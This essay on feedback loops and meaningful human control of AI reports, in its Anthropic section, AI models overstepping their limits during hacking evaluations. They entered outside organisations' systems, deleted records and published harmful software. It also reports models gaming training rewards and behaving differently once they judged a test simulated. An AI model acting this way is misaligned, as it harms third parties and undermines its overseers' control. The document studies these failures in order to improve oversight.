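If the reporting deadline runs from the day a company learns of an incident, as the EU's does, it will shorten only the 29 days when OpenAI knew about the breach and said nothing. To shorten the 54 days before it found out, companies would have to monitor their agents while the agents are working.

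### Anthropic's test incidents

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, which prompted Anthropic to look through its own records. Anthropic started on 23 July with records of tests of Claude's hacking skills, and stopped all such tests the same day after finding signs that Claude might have reached the internet. By 24 July it had found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the real systems of outside organisations. It notified the organisations on 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July.

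Anthropic took one day to find the incidents once it started looking, and a week to make them public. But the earliest of the three happened in April, so at least 84 days had passed before anyone noticed. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected anything themselves. In one incident, a model got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems.

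Anthropic corrected this account in September. Its first search had missed a set of test records that also involved internet access. The company came across them in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They contained a fourth incident, which dated from January and had gone unnoticed for at least six months. Anthropic then screened about 481 million records and found no other case as severe. It also reported in September that the model in the database incident had deleted records.

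Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure. The models had been told they had no internet access, and they seemed to believe the real systems were part of a simulation. After two more months of work, Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. The company said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models said they believed. Closing off the internet would have been enough if the July explanation were right, but the September explanation meant the models also needed further training.

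Anthropic was still right to publish early, because the organisations needed to know at once and the stopped tests could do no more harm. An early diagnosis is useful as long as people keep investigating after announcing it.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company trains Claude on large numbers of practice tasks, some of which have flaws that reward cheating. By spring 2026 it was producing new tasks faster than it could check them, and flaws began to appear faster than it could fix them. When this happens, the delay in the feedback loop keeps growing. For example, if a company finds 12 flawed tasks a week and can fix 10, 104 are waiting after a year, and a newly found one waits more than ten weeks.

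Anthropic responded in April by freezing all changes to these tasks for about a month. Staff rebuilt the system for checking the tasks, flagged more than 10% of them, and reinstated those only after fixing them. Anthropic had taken a smaller interim measure in February, when it discarded three days of training after a model learned to game its rewards. Neither step caught every problem, and reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in use for longer. Anthropic suspects that the remaining flaws contributed to the incidents, although it found no single root cause.

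### Epic's sepsis model

Anthropic had the records of its failures and only needed to search them. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, made a model to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used the model before any large independent test had appeared. Each hospital also had the records it needed to judge the model, but nobody was obliged to analyse them.

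*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores from Epic's model with the outcomes of about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model scored 0.63 for distinguishing patients with sepsis from others, on a measure where chance would give 0.5. Epic had reported scores between 0.76 and 0.83. At the alert threshold examined, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only about one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis.

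Doctors have nothing to notice when an alert is missing, and a busy hospital that bought the model as a finished product has little reason to search its records for missed cases. Epic objected that the study had ignored the tuning hospitals should do before using the model. That is a fair point about how the model should be used, but it also means the model's performance depended on work that Epic left to hospitals.

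In October 2022 the news site STAT reported that Epic had changed the model's definition of sepsis and now recommended that hospitals train the model on their own patients' data before using it. The records in the Michigan study ended in October 2019, about three years before the reported revision, and each hospital still had to install the new version.

A hospital could easily misjudge such a model. In a later Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran and colleagues (2024) found that much of the older version's apparent accuracy came from predictions made after doctors had begun to suspect sepsis. Some of the model's inputs, such as orders for tests or treatment, reflected those suspicions. A hospital that checks the revised version should therefore count only warnings that come early enough to help.

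### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch parents complained for years about how the tax authority treated them, but their complaints did not correct the system. From 2013, the authority used a model to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of being wrong. Amnesty International explains in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model treated non-Dutch nationality as a risk factor. Officials then checked the applications with the highest risk scores, but were not told why those applications had scored high.

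If a check found a small error, such as a missing signature, the authority could demand that parents repay the entire benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. Families lost their savings and sometimes their homes.

Many parents objected, but each objection concerned one family's file, and the official who answered it could not change the model or the repayment rule. Some families waited a very long time for an answer. The courts also did little to help, because the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the strict rule until October 2019.

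Other warnings failed too. In March 2017 one of the authority's lawyers advised that it had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. The authority did not follow this advice, which became public only in 2020. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised how the authority had treated more than 200 families. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, and the government resigned a month later.

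The software was only partly to blame for this. The model only selected applications for a check. The repayment rule and the authority's deep suspicion of parents caused much of the harm, and the authority also pursued some groups of families without relying on the model's scores. A more accurate model would not have changed the rule. The families' objections were evidence that the policy was unjust, but the objection procedure only covered whether officials had applied it correctly.

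### Where no channel exists

The Dutch parents had an address to write to, but in three common situations information about a fault has no regular route to the designers, or the correction has no regular route back.

Some companies publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, for anyone to download. The provider can't withdraw the copies or see how people use them. Users and researchers may report faults in public forums, and the provider can release a better version, but nobody has to install it. If 30% of users never update, the old version still does about 30% of its former harm, and the loop delay for those users never ends.

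Armed forces, power stations and some hospitals keep systems off the internet, so someone has to carry logs out and updates in by hand. Suppose a technician visits every 90 days, collects the logs on one visit and brings the correction on the next. A fault that starts at a random time continues for 45 days on average before the first visit and another 90 before the second, so the average delay is about 135 days even if the engineers always have the correction ready in time. Secrecy can lengthen the delay, because staff may not be allowed to describe the failure to the provider.

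*Customers whose data are not retained.* Banks, law firms and others often require an AI provider to delete their conversations immediately. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a product that combines such deletion with automated monitoring for misuse. Software can then block a dangerous request as it arrives, but if nobody keeps the conversation, engineers can't review it to find out why an ordinary answer was wrong. The customer could restore part of this feedback by keeping its own records and sending the provider selected examples.

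In each of these cases the deployer can still watch the system and stop using it. A hospital with an isolated alert system can compare alerts with outcomes, and an engineer with a downloaded model can retrain it. The feedback loop then runs inside one organisation, but this requires people with the skill and authority to act on what they find, and a small clinic that has downloaded a free model probably has no one with either.

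### Substitutes for feedback

When designers can't learn from use, people can limit the consequences of what the designers don't know, most simply by using the system for less. A hospital might run an isolated alert only on wards whose patients resemble those in the original tests, or let it advise doctors without paging them. This reduces the chance of a fault and the harm it can do each day. However, it withholds a useful tool from other patients, and it doesn't protect anyone if conditions change on the permitted wards.

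An expiry date limits how long an unnoticed fault can last. If permission to use a system lapses every 180 days and a fault starts at a random time in that period, the fault will run for 90 days on average. At ten harms a day, that makes 900 harms, as many as in the slow version of the benefits example. With a period of 30 days, the average falls to 150 harms. But frequent renewals are expensive, and a system that stops on a fixed date may stop when people need it most. A provider also can't enforce an expiry date on downloaded weights, because a user can remove any lock that comes with them.

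An expiry date helps only if someone checks the system before renewing the permission. Periodic re-approval requires this check, but its value depends on the evidence reviewers use. If they look only at the original test results, they will approve the system again, however much its surroundings have changed. They need recent cases from the place where it runs to check whether the assumptions behind the first approval still hold. In the hospital example, a pharmacist who reviewed the alert every six months might have noticed, before a nurse found one of the new patients in poor condition, that these patients took heart medicines.

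A provider can get a different kind of evidence from a test deployment, in which it runs the same system in a place it can observe and tells everyone else what it learns. A military supplier might do this at a training base, and the provider of an open model might work with a few companies that agree to share their records. Australia's planned rules would require evaluation of open models, according to Computertrends. Evaluation could reveal faults in a model, but not the particular conditions in which each user will later run it.

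The test sites also have to resemble the others, and a few test sites can miss a rare fault as easily as a small first stage of a release can. If a fault appears only under a condition found at 5% of sites, the provider would need 59 randomly chosen test sites for a 95% chance of including at least one with that condition. Deliberately choosing unusual sites would help if the provider can guess what makes a site unusual.

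Anthropic's experience is a reason for caution about simulated tests. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic rebuilt the most worrying one as a simulation. The model responsible took severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. The newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about using the result to predict their behaviour in the real world. The original incidents had also happened during tests, so a test deployment needs monitoring and a way to stop it as much as any other use does.

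These substitutes work best together and in stable surroundings. An isolated alert on a ward that changes little may be safe enough with narrow limits, a review every six months and a monitored copy in another hospital. If a system is used with new people and in new situations every week, a review every six months would mostly find faults that had already caused harm for months.

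## Is a closed loop necessary for meaningful control over time?

An isolated hospital alert with narrow limits and a review every six months may run for years without harming anyone. That makes it safe, but it doesn't show whether anyone controls it. Similarly, one image classifier labelled new pictures correctly even though it recognised wolves by the snow behind them.

The claim that control depends on a closed loop has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, people must actually revise the system from time to time. In the weak version, they only need to be able to detect a problem, decide how to respond and carry out that decision. Some objections refute the strong version but not the weak one.

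### Changing conditions and values

In *A Socio-Technical Feedback Loop for Responsible Military AI Life-Cycles*, Heijnen, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues propose a method for keeping military AI under meaningful human control for as long as it is in service. Their Socio-Technical Feedback loop consists of four nested loops.

| Loop | What people decide there | What can make them reconsider |
|---|---|---|
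| Governance | Laws, principles and policies | Experience with systems in use; changes in society |
| Design | The roles of people and AI, and the requirements that follow from laws and values | Developers who find that the requirements conflict |
| Development | How to build and test the system and train its users | Tests that show the system doesn't meet its requirements |
| Operation | When to use the system, and within what limits | Observations before, during or after a mission |

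Governance is the slowest loop and operation is the fastest. Each larger loop sets the terms for the loops inside it and receives feedback from them. Heijnen and colleagues also sort methods of control by whether they take under ten seconds, up to a day, or longer. All the governance, design and development methods they list take more than a day. Therefore, on the first day of a new problem, only the people operating the system can respond, for example by taking remote control of a surveillance robot.

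Their example is a military base in a city, where attackers drive cars full of explosives at the gate. The commander installs guns that can fire automatically within a set zone once a guard has given the order. People from the base sometimes have to be in that zone. Before the guns go into use, officials review them under existing rules, and the results shape the operators' display and what the guns do when something fails. Afterwards, staff keep assessing incidents against public values. What they learn can change the training, the design or even the ethical guidelines.

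Heijnen and colleagues claim that without such feedback a system would stay the same while its context changed, and would eventually violate the moral values of the day. The reasoning has four steps:

1. To satisfy the tracking condition at a given time, a system has to respond to the moral reasons that are relevant at that time.
2. Conditions and values change.
3. A system that nobody revises responds only to the reasons its designers built into it.
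4. Sooner or later, it will therefore fail the tracking condition.

The third step needs more support, because the people around the software can adapt even if the software doesn't, as watchful nurses do. The fourth step also doesn't specify whether the failure comes before or after the system is retired. Heijnen and colleagues were still trying out their method on realistic cases, so they have no evidence yet that it keeps real systems in line with people's values.

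Values can change in several ways, and feedback from operation doesn't reveal all of them. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed a classification in *Design for value change* (2018). *Value Change and Technological Design* (2023), by Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues including van de Poel, distinguishes five kinds of change. The examples in the table come from that paper.

| Kind of change | Example | What observing the technology in use could reveal |
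|---|---|---|
| A new value emerges | Sustainability in energy technology | Environmental damage, but not how much people care about it |
| A value becomes relevant to a technology | Health, once people living near wind turbines suffer from the noise | The harm to health |
| Priorities shift | Car designers give more weight to the safety of cyclists and pedestrians | Who gets hurt, but not whose safety should come first |
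| A value changes its meaning | People come to think of privacy in terms of data more than of space | People's discomfort, as with Google's camera glasses, which seemed intrusive even when they weren't recording |
| A value leads to new requirements | The European Union bans battery cages | Little, because legislators make the change |

Designers therefore need information from public debate and legislation as well as from operation. Van Der Weij and colleagues recommend continuing the design process throughout a product's life, monitoring the relevant values continuously and redesigning where necessary. They suggest large opinion surveys and ValueMonitor, a program that traces values in texts. Competition may leave little room for this. TU Delft's *How to incorporate changing values in new technology?* observes that companies developing generative AI have hardly any time to think about values,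 let alone changing ones, and van de Poel calls this worrying.

### Knowledge that goes out of date

The tracing condition depends on someone's understanding of the system. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* likewise bases control first on knowledge of a weapon's functions and effects and awareness of the situation on the ground.

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias wrote that such knowledge passes from maker to user through the operating manual, which transfers control to the operator by specifying what the machine will do in normal use. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who burns down his own house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because nobody expects candles to do that.

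An AI system's manual can become wrong without anyone editing it. Suppose the manual for the hospital alert states that the alert catches 90% of patients who are getting worse, but it catches only 70% after the clinic's patients arrive. Staff who rely on the old figure have lost some of the control that the manual gave them. That control hasn't returned to the provider, because the provider doesn't know about the change either.

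The people who understood the system also leave. If there were three of them at release and each has a 15% chance of leaving in any year, the chance that all three have left is 17% after five years and 52% after ten. Good documentation can preserve what they knew, but their successors also need to observe the system in use to learn what has changed since.

This argument supports less of the loop than the argument from change does. It shows why people need to observe, report and diagnose, but not why they need to revise. A clinical lead may understand the alert well enough to know exactly which patients it misses. But if she can neither change it nor stop it, she still doesn't control it, and her responsibility exceeds her authority.

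### What any controller needs

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents, treats safety as a problem of control. She draws on control theory, in which a controller needs a goal, a way to act on the process it controls, a model of that process and a way to observe its state. The controller may be a person, a machine or an organisation. Accidents often happen when the controller's model no longer matches the process.

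The provider of the hospital alert has a goal and can act by releasing a new version. Its model of the process includes the belief that the pulse rises in patients who are getting worse. Without reports from the hospital, the provider can't observe that this belief is wrong for many of the new patients.

Late observations also reduce control. Matthias describes a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm. A radio signal takes 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias wouldn't hold the technician responsible, because she had too little control. By the time her response to a picture reaches Mars, the picture is 40 minutes old, and a vehicle moving at five centimetres a second has travelled 120 metres.

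Control theory also allows for controllers without feedback. A timer that turns on street lights at set hours works well because its designer could predict when it gets dark. The trouble starts when changes are unpredictable and add up. Suppose the gap between a model's estimated risk and the true risk shifts at random each month, typically by one percentage point up or down. After n months the typical gap is √n points:

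- 7.7 points after five years without correction;
- 3.5 points after a year, if someone corrects the model annually;
- 1.7 points after three months, if someone corrects it quarterly.

If the shifts cancel out, as seasonal ones tend to, much less needs correcting. The amount of feedback a system needs therefore depends on whether the changes around it accumulate.

A controller that meets all of Leveson's conditions can still pursue a bad goal, so someone has to examine the goal, and that person also needs feedback. In the Dutch armed forces, reports on the use of weapons can lead commanders to adjust the rules of engagement. The government also evaluates missions afterwards, but the findings often don't influence the mandate for the next one. One likely reason is that the United Nations or NATO writes the mandate, while the evaluation is national. The people who decide what a weapon is for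 may therefore learn very little, even if engineers and soldiers learn from each use.

Heijnen and colleagues see a similar weakness in the governance of military AI. Committees and public debates are often one-off, and experience with particular systems reaches them only haphazardly. Accountability also needs a body that can demand explanations and impose consequences, and that body can't judge how a weapon was used if it never receives the records of its use.

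### Systems that may never need a redesign

Some systems are in use too briefly for anyone to revise them. In *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons*, Umbrello (2021) discusses the researcher Merel Ekelhof's example of an air strike on a military compound. The pilot flies at night in heavy rain and can't see the target. Planners have already chosen the target and the weapons, estimated the harm to civilians and checked that the strike is lawful. The pilot flies within range and releases bombs that steer themselves by GPS.

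Umbrello concludes that the military organisation exercises most of the control before the aircraft takes off. But in the final step of the strike, people assess its effects, perhaps with help from troops on the ground. Their assessment comes too late to help control that bomb, but it can help control the next one of the same type.

Designers can also try to make later revisions unnecessary. Van Der Weij and colleagues call a design value-robust if it remains good enough when people rank or interpret the relevant values differently. They recommend choosing the design with the best average score across several sets of values. Suppose three designs for the hospital alert score as follows:

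| Design | Today's values | More concern about missed patients | More concern about false alarms | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 50 | 35 | 60 |
| B | 75 | 70 | 65 | 70 |
| C | 90 | 96 | 30 | 72 |

Design A is best for today and C has the best average, but C would be a poor choice if people came to care more about false alarms. A hospital that doesn't expect to revise the alert should prefer B, which never scores below 65.

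Robust design only protects against changes that somebody thought of. It can also make other changes harder to handle, because designers may give up adaptability for technical robustness. Someone still has to notice when a system leaves the conditions it was built for. A tightly bounded system may need no redesign, but people have to keep checking the bounds.

### Responsiveness without revision

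The theory behind the tracking and tracing conditions doesn't itself seem to require that anyone revise a system over time. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), Fischer and Ravizza test whether a process responds to reasons by imagining the same process in other circumstances. For example, a man takes the bus to work every day, but would walk if he heard that the drivers were on strike. His way of deciding responds to reasons, even if there has been no strike for 20 years and he has never changed how he decides. A machine might respond to reasons in the same way without anyone ever redesigning it.

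This is a good objection to the strong version of the claim. But the test applies to the process as it works at the time of the action, so a system that passes at release may fail later. Even on its first day, the hospital alert would have missed patients whose medicines kept their pulse slow. If such patients were among the relevant circumstances, the alert failed the test from the start. Otherwise, it began to fail the test when they arrived.

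The larger system includes the people around the software. If a nurse's report would lead to a correction, that system responds to a reason the software misses, even before anyone has sent a report. A fire brigade similarly protects a town in a year without fires. People therefore don't have to revise a system to control it, but they must actually be able to revise it. A provider could test this ability by sending a harmless, made-up fault report through its own channels to see whether and how quickly it reaches an engineer.

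### Switching a system off

Withdrawing a system as soon as it stops serving its purpose requires every step of the loop except the redesign, from noticing the problem to checking that nobody is still using the system. Someone who can do this may seem to have all the control they need, even if the system is never redesigned. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also want people to be able to decide that an AI system is unacceptable in certain contexts.

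A more serious difficulty is that stopping can be dangerous. Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven (2023), in *Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI*, imagine a military compound under attack from dozens of small drones carrying grenades, while refugees approach on foot. The commander shoots down only the drones that aren't above the refugees, until the picture from her own observation drone disappears. She has three options:

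- keep firing and risk killing refugees;
- cease fire and leave the compound exposed, and soon the refugees too;
- switch to an automatic mode that avoids drones above people but is less accurate than a skilled operator.

The commander chooses the automatic mode, whose quality depends on its designers. If it had misjudged crowds in earlier use, the designers could have improved it only if they had heard about those errors. Being able to switch a system off is enough when people can manage without it, but here it gives the commander little control over what happens to the refugees.

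### A duty of care

Another objection is that monitoring may be something careful owners ought to do, but not part of control. A driver who never has his brakes checked is careless, but he controls the car for as long as the brakes work. Similarly, if two hospitals use the same alert for similar patients and only one monitors it, the alert serves both equally well as long as nothing changes. The objection is right that neglect doesn't in itself change how a system responds.

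But a driver with unchecked brakes still watches the road. A hospital that never compares alerts with outcomes is more like a driver on a straight road with his eyes closed. If he stays in his lane, it is only by luck. Responsibility for a result normally includes checking now and then that whatever is supposed to produce it still works.

Managers who neglect to monitor can also be responsible for harm they didn't foresee, just as a drunk driver is. But even if someone is to blame, patients the alert misses still don't get a doctor, so the alert fails the tracking condition.

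### When learning takes control away

The arguments so far depend on the assumption that feedback gives people more control. Matthias warns that machines that keep learning in use can escape their makers' control. One of his examples is a skyscraper's lift controller that learns by trial and error. During a week-long conference on one floor, it should learn to keep idle lifts waiting there, then change its behaviour again when the conference ends.

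Suppose such a system leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but it couldn't have predicted this wait, because the controller has changed its own parameters since delivery. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible for the wait, and introduces the term "responsibility gap" for such cases. He also argues that a machine that learns by trial and error will unavoidably make errors, so they aren't simply product flaws.

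In the lift example, data from operation change the machine's behaviour, but no person examines the data and decides on the change. The lift adapts without a closed loop, as does an alert that adjusts itself overnight. Matthias's argument therefore counts against leaving people out of such decisions.

His conclusion is also too strong. A manufacturer that can't predict every wait can still limit how long people wait. For example, a rule that sends the next free lift to any call unanswered for three minutes would probably have spared the executive, and the controller could still have learned everything else. The manufacturer decides whether to include such a rule, so it can be held responsible for leaving it out.

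Putting a person in charge of approving each version doesn't remove the worry entirely. Approval may mean little for several reasons:

- *The approver can't see what the model has learned.* Matthias points out that engineers can read and correct the explicit rules of an expert system, an older kind of AI, but can judge a neural network only by testing its behaviour.
- *Versions change too fast.* If people need a week to understand a version and a new one appears every hour, the version they have just understood is 168 versions old.
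- *Too many people and machines contribute.* Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to say who is responsible for what it did.

Fischer and Ravizza argue that people make a process their own partly by taking responsibility for it. If so, someone who has taken responsibility for one version of a model hasn't yet done so for a version that works differently, unless she knowingly accepted a range of versions in advance. Feedback therefore weakens tracing when it changes a system faster than the responsible people can update their understanding of it.

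### Three test cases

Goalkeeper is a gun system that protects Dutch naval ships from incoming missiles at close range. Elands and colleagues mention it as a fairly predictable system in a bounded context, where a simple set of rules may be enough. On the open sea, those rules might not need to change for years, because a missile flying towards the ship is always a threat.

But a ship can sail into a busy strait with civilian aircraft and drones nearby. Elands and colleagues recommend periodic checks and, if necessary, repeating one or more of the loops before a new mission. This may lead only to a restriction, such as a ban on automatic fire near an airport. Such a weapon can stay under control without redesign if someone compares each mission with the conditions for which the weapon was tested and has the authority to restrict its use. The proposal comes from a position paper, and Elands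 and colleagues acknowledge that the method still needs a lot of research.

Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate what share of borrowers won't repay their loans, and reviews it every January. The bank can tolerate a gap of two percentage points between the predicted and actual share. In an ordinary year the gap grows by 0.1 points a month and reaches 1.2 points, so the review comes in time. In a recession it grows by one point a month, so it passes the limit after two months and the bank relies on a misleading model for the other ten.

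The review can also fail in an ordinary year. Customers may come to think it unfair to judge borrowers by their neighbourhood, and a bank that reviews only accuracy won't notice. The manager who approves the model each year may also know little about it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn that an employer who merely signs off an AI system's hiring recommendations may have the final authority but lack the ability to use it, and the same may be true of this manager.

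The yearly review is therefore enough only when times are stable and the manager really examines the model. To handle a recession, the bank also needs a signal that triggers an early review, and loan officers who can decide applications themselves until the model is corrected.

**A model that updates hourly without human approval.** Suppose a video site retrains its recommendation model every hour on what people watch, and nobody understands the current version. The model responds to change much faster than the gun or the credit model, but only to changes that affect viewing. If a dangerous stunt becomes popular with children, the model will recommend it to more of them. There is no closed loop, because no person decides on the updates.

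The site could regain some control by having people approve a range of permitted changes, much as an FDA change control plan does for medical devices. They would set the tests each version must pass and the conditions for returning to an earlier version, and review these rules every week. They should also limit the total change since the last version a person approved, because small hourly changes add up.

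Someone can then take responsibility for the whole range, as long as every version within it would be acceptable. Acceptability is much easier to establish for suggested code edits than for videos recommended to children.

### A graded answer

A system can be under meaningful human control today without a closed loop. But people can't count on this beyond the period for which they have good reason to expect stable conditions and values. The following answer for longer periods is a synthesis of the arguments above, and nobody has tested it. People keep meaningful control over a system to the extent that:

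1. the feedback loop is fast relative to changes in conditions and values;
2. it passes through a decision by a person who understands the system and can answer for it;
3. an interim measure limits the harm during the loop delay.

For gradual changes, the first condition has a simple form:

T ≤ a / r

Here T is the loop delay, a is the largest gap people can accept between what the system does and what it should do, and r is the speed at which the gap grows. The bank accepts a gap of two points. If the gap grows by 0.1 points a month, the bank has 20 months to notice and correct it, but at one point a month it has only two months. A sudden change may exceed the limit at once, and the bank then needs an event that triggers a check, and an interim measure.

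| Case | Fast enough? | Responsible decision? | Interim measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed defensive weapon | Yes, with a check before each new mission | Yes, if someone with authority compares the mission with the tested conditions | Restricting automatic fire |
| Credit model | In ordinary years, but not in a recession | Only if the manager examines the model before signing | Decisions by loan officers |
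| Hourly model | For viewing habits, but not for values | Only if people approve the range of changes | Return to an earlier version |

Acting quickly can conflict with deciding responsibly, since careful decisions take time. A good interim measure eases this conflict and can make up for a slow redesign, but not for the absence of anyone who understands the system and takes responsibility for it, because the tracing condition would then fail.

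The formula is harder to apply to values than to error rates. Surveys may show that people care more about privacy than they did five years ago, but they don't show how much less acceptable a particular system becomes each month. The limit a is also a value judgment, and a provider that sets it generously can call almost any loop fast enough. The bank may tolerate many more wrongful rejections than its applicants would. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say that deciding how much control is enough requires studying the particular situation closely. That study should include the people affected by the errors, since the provider and the deployer may save money by correcting the system late.
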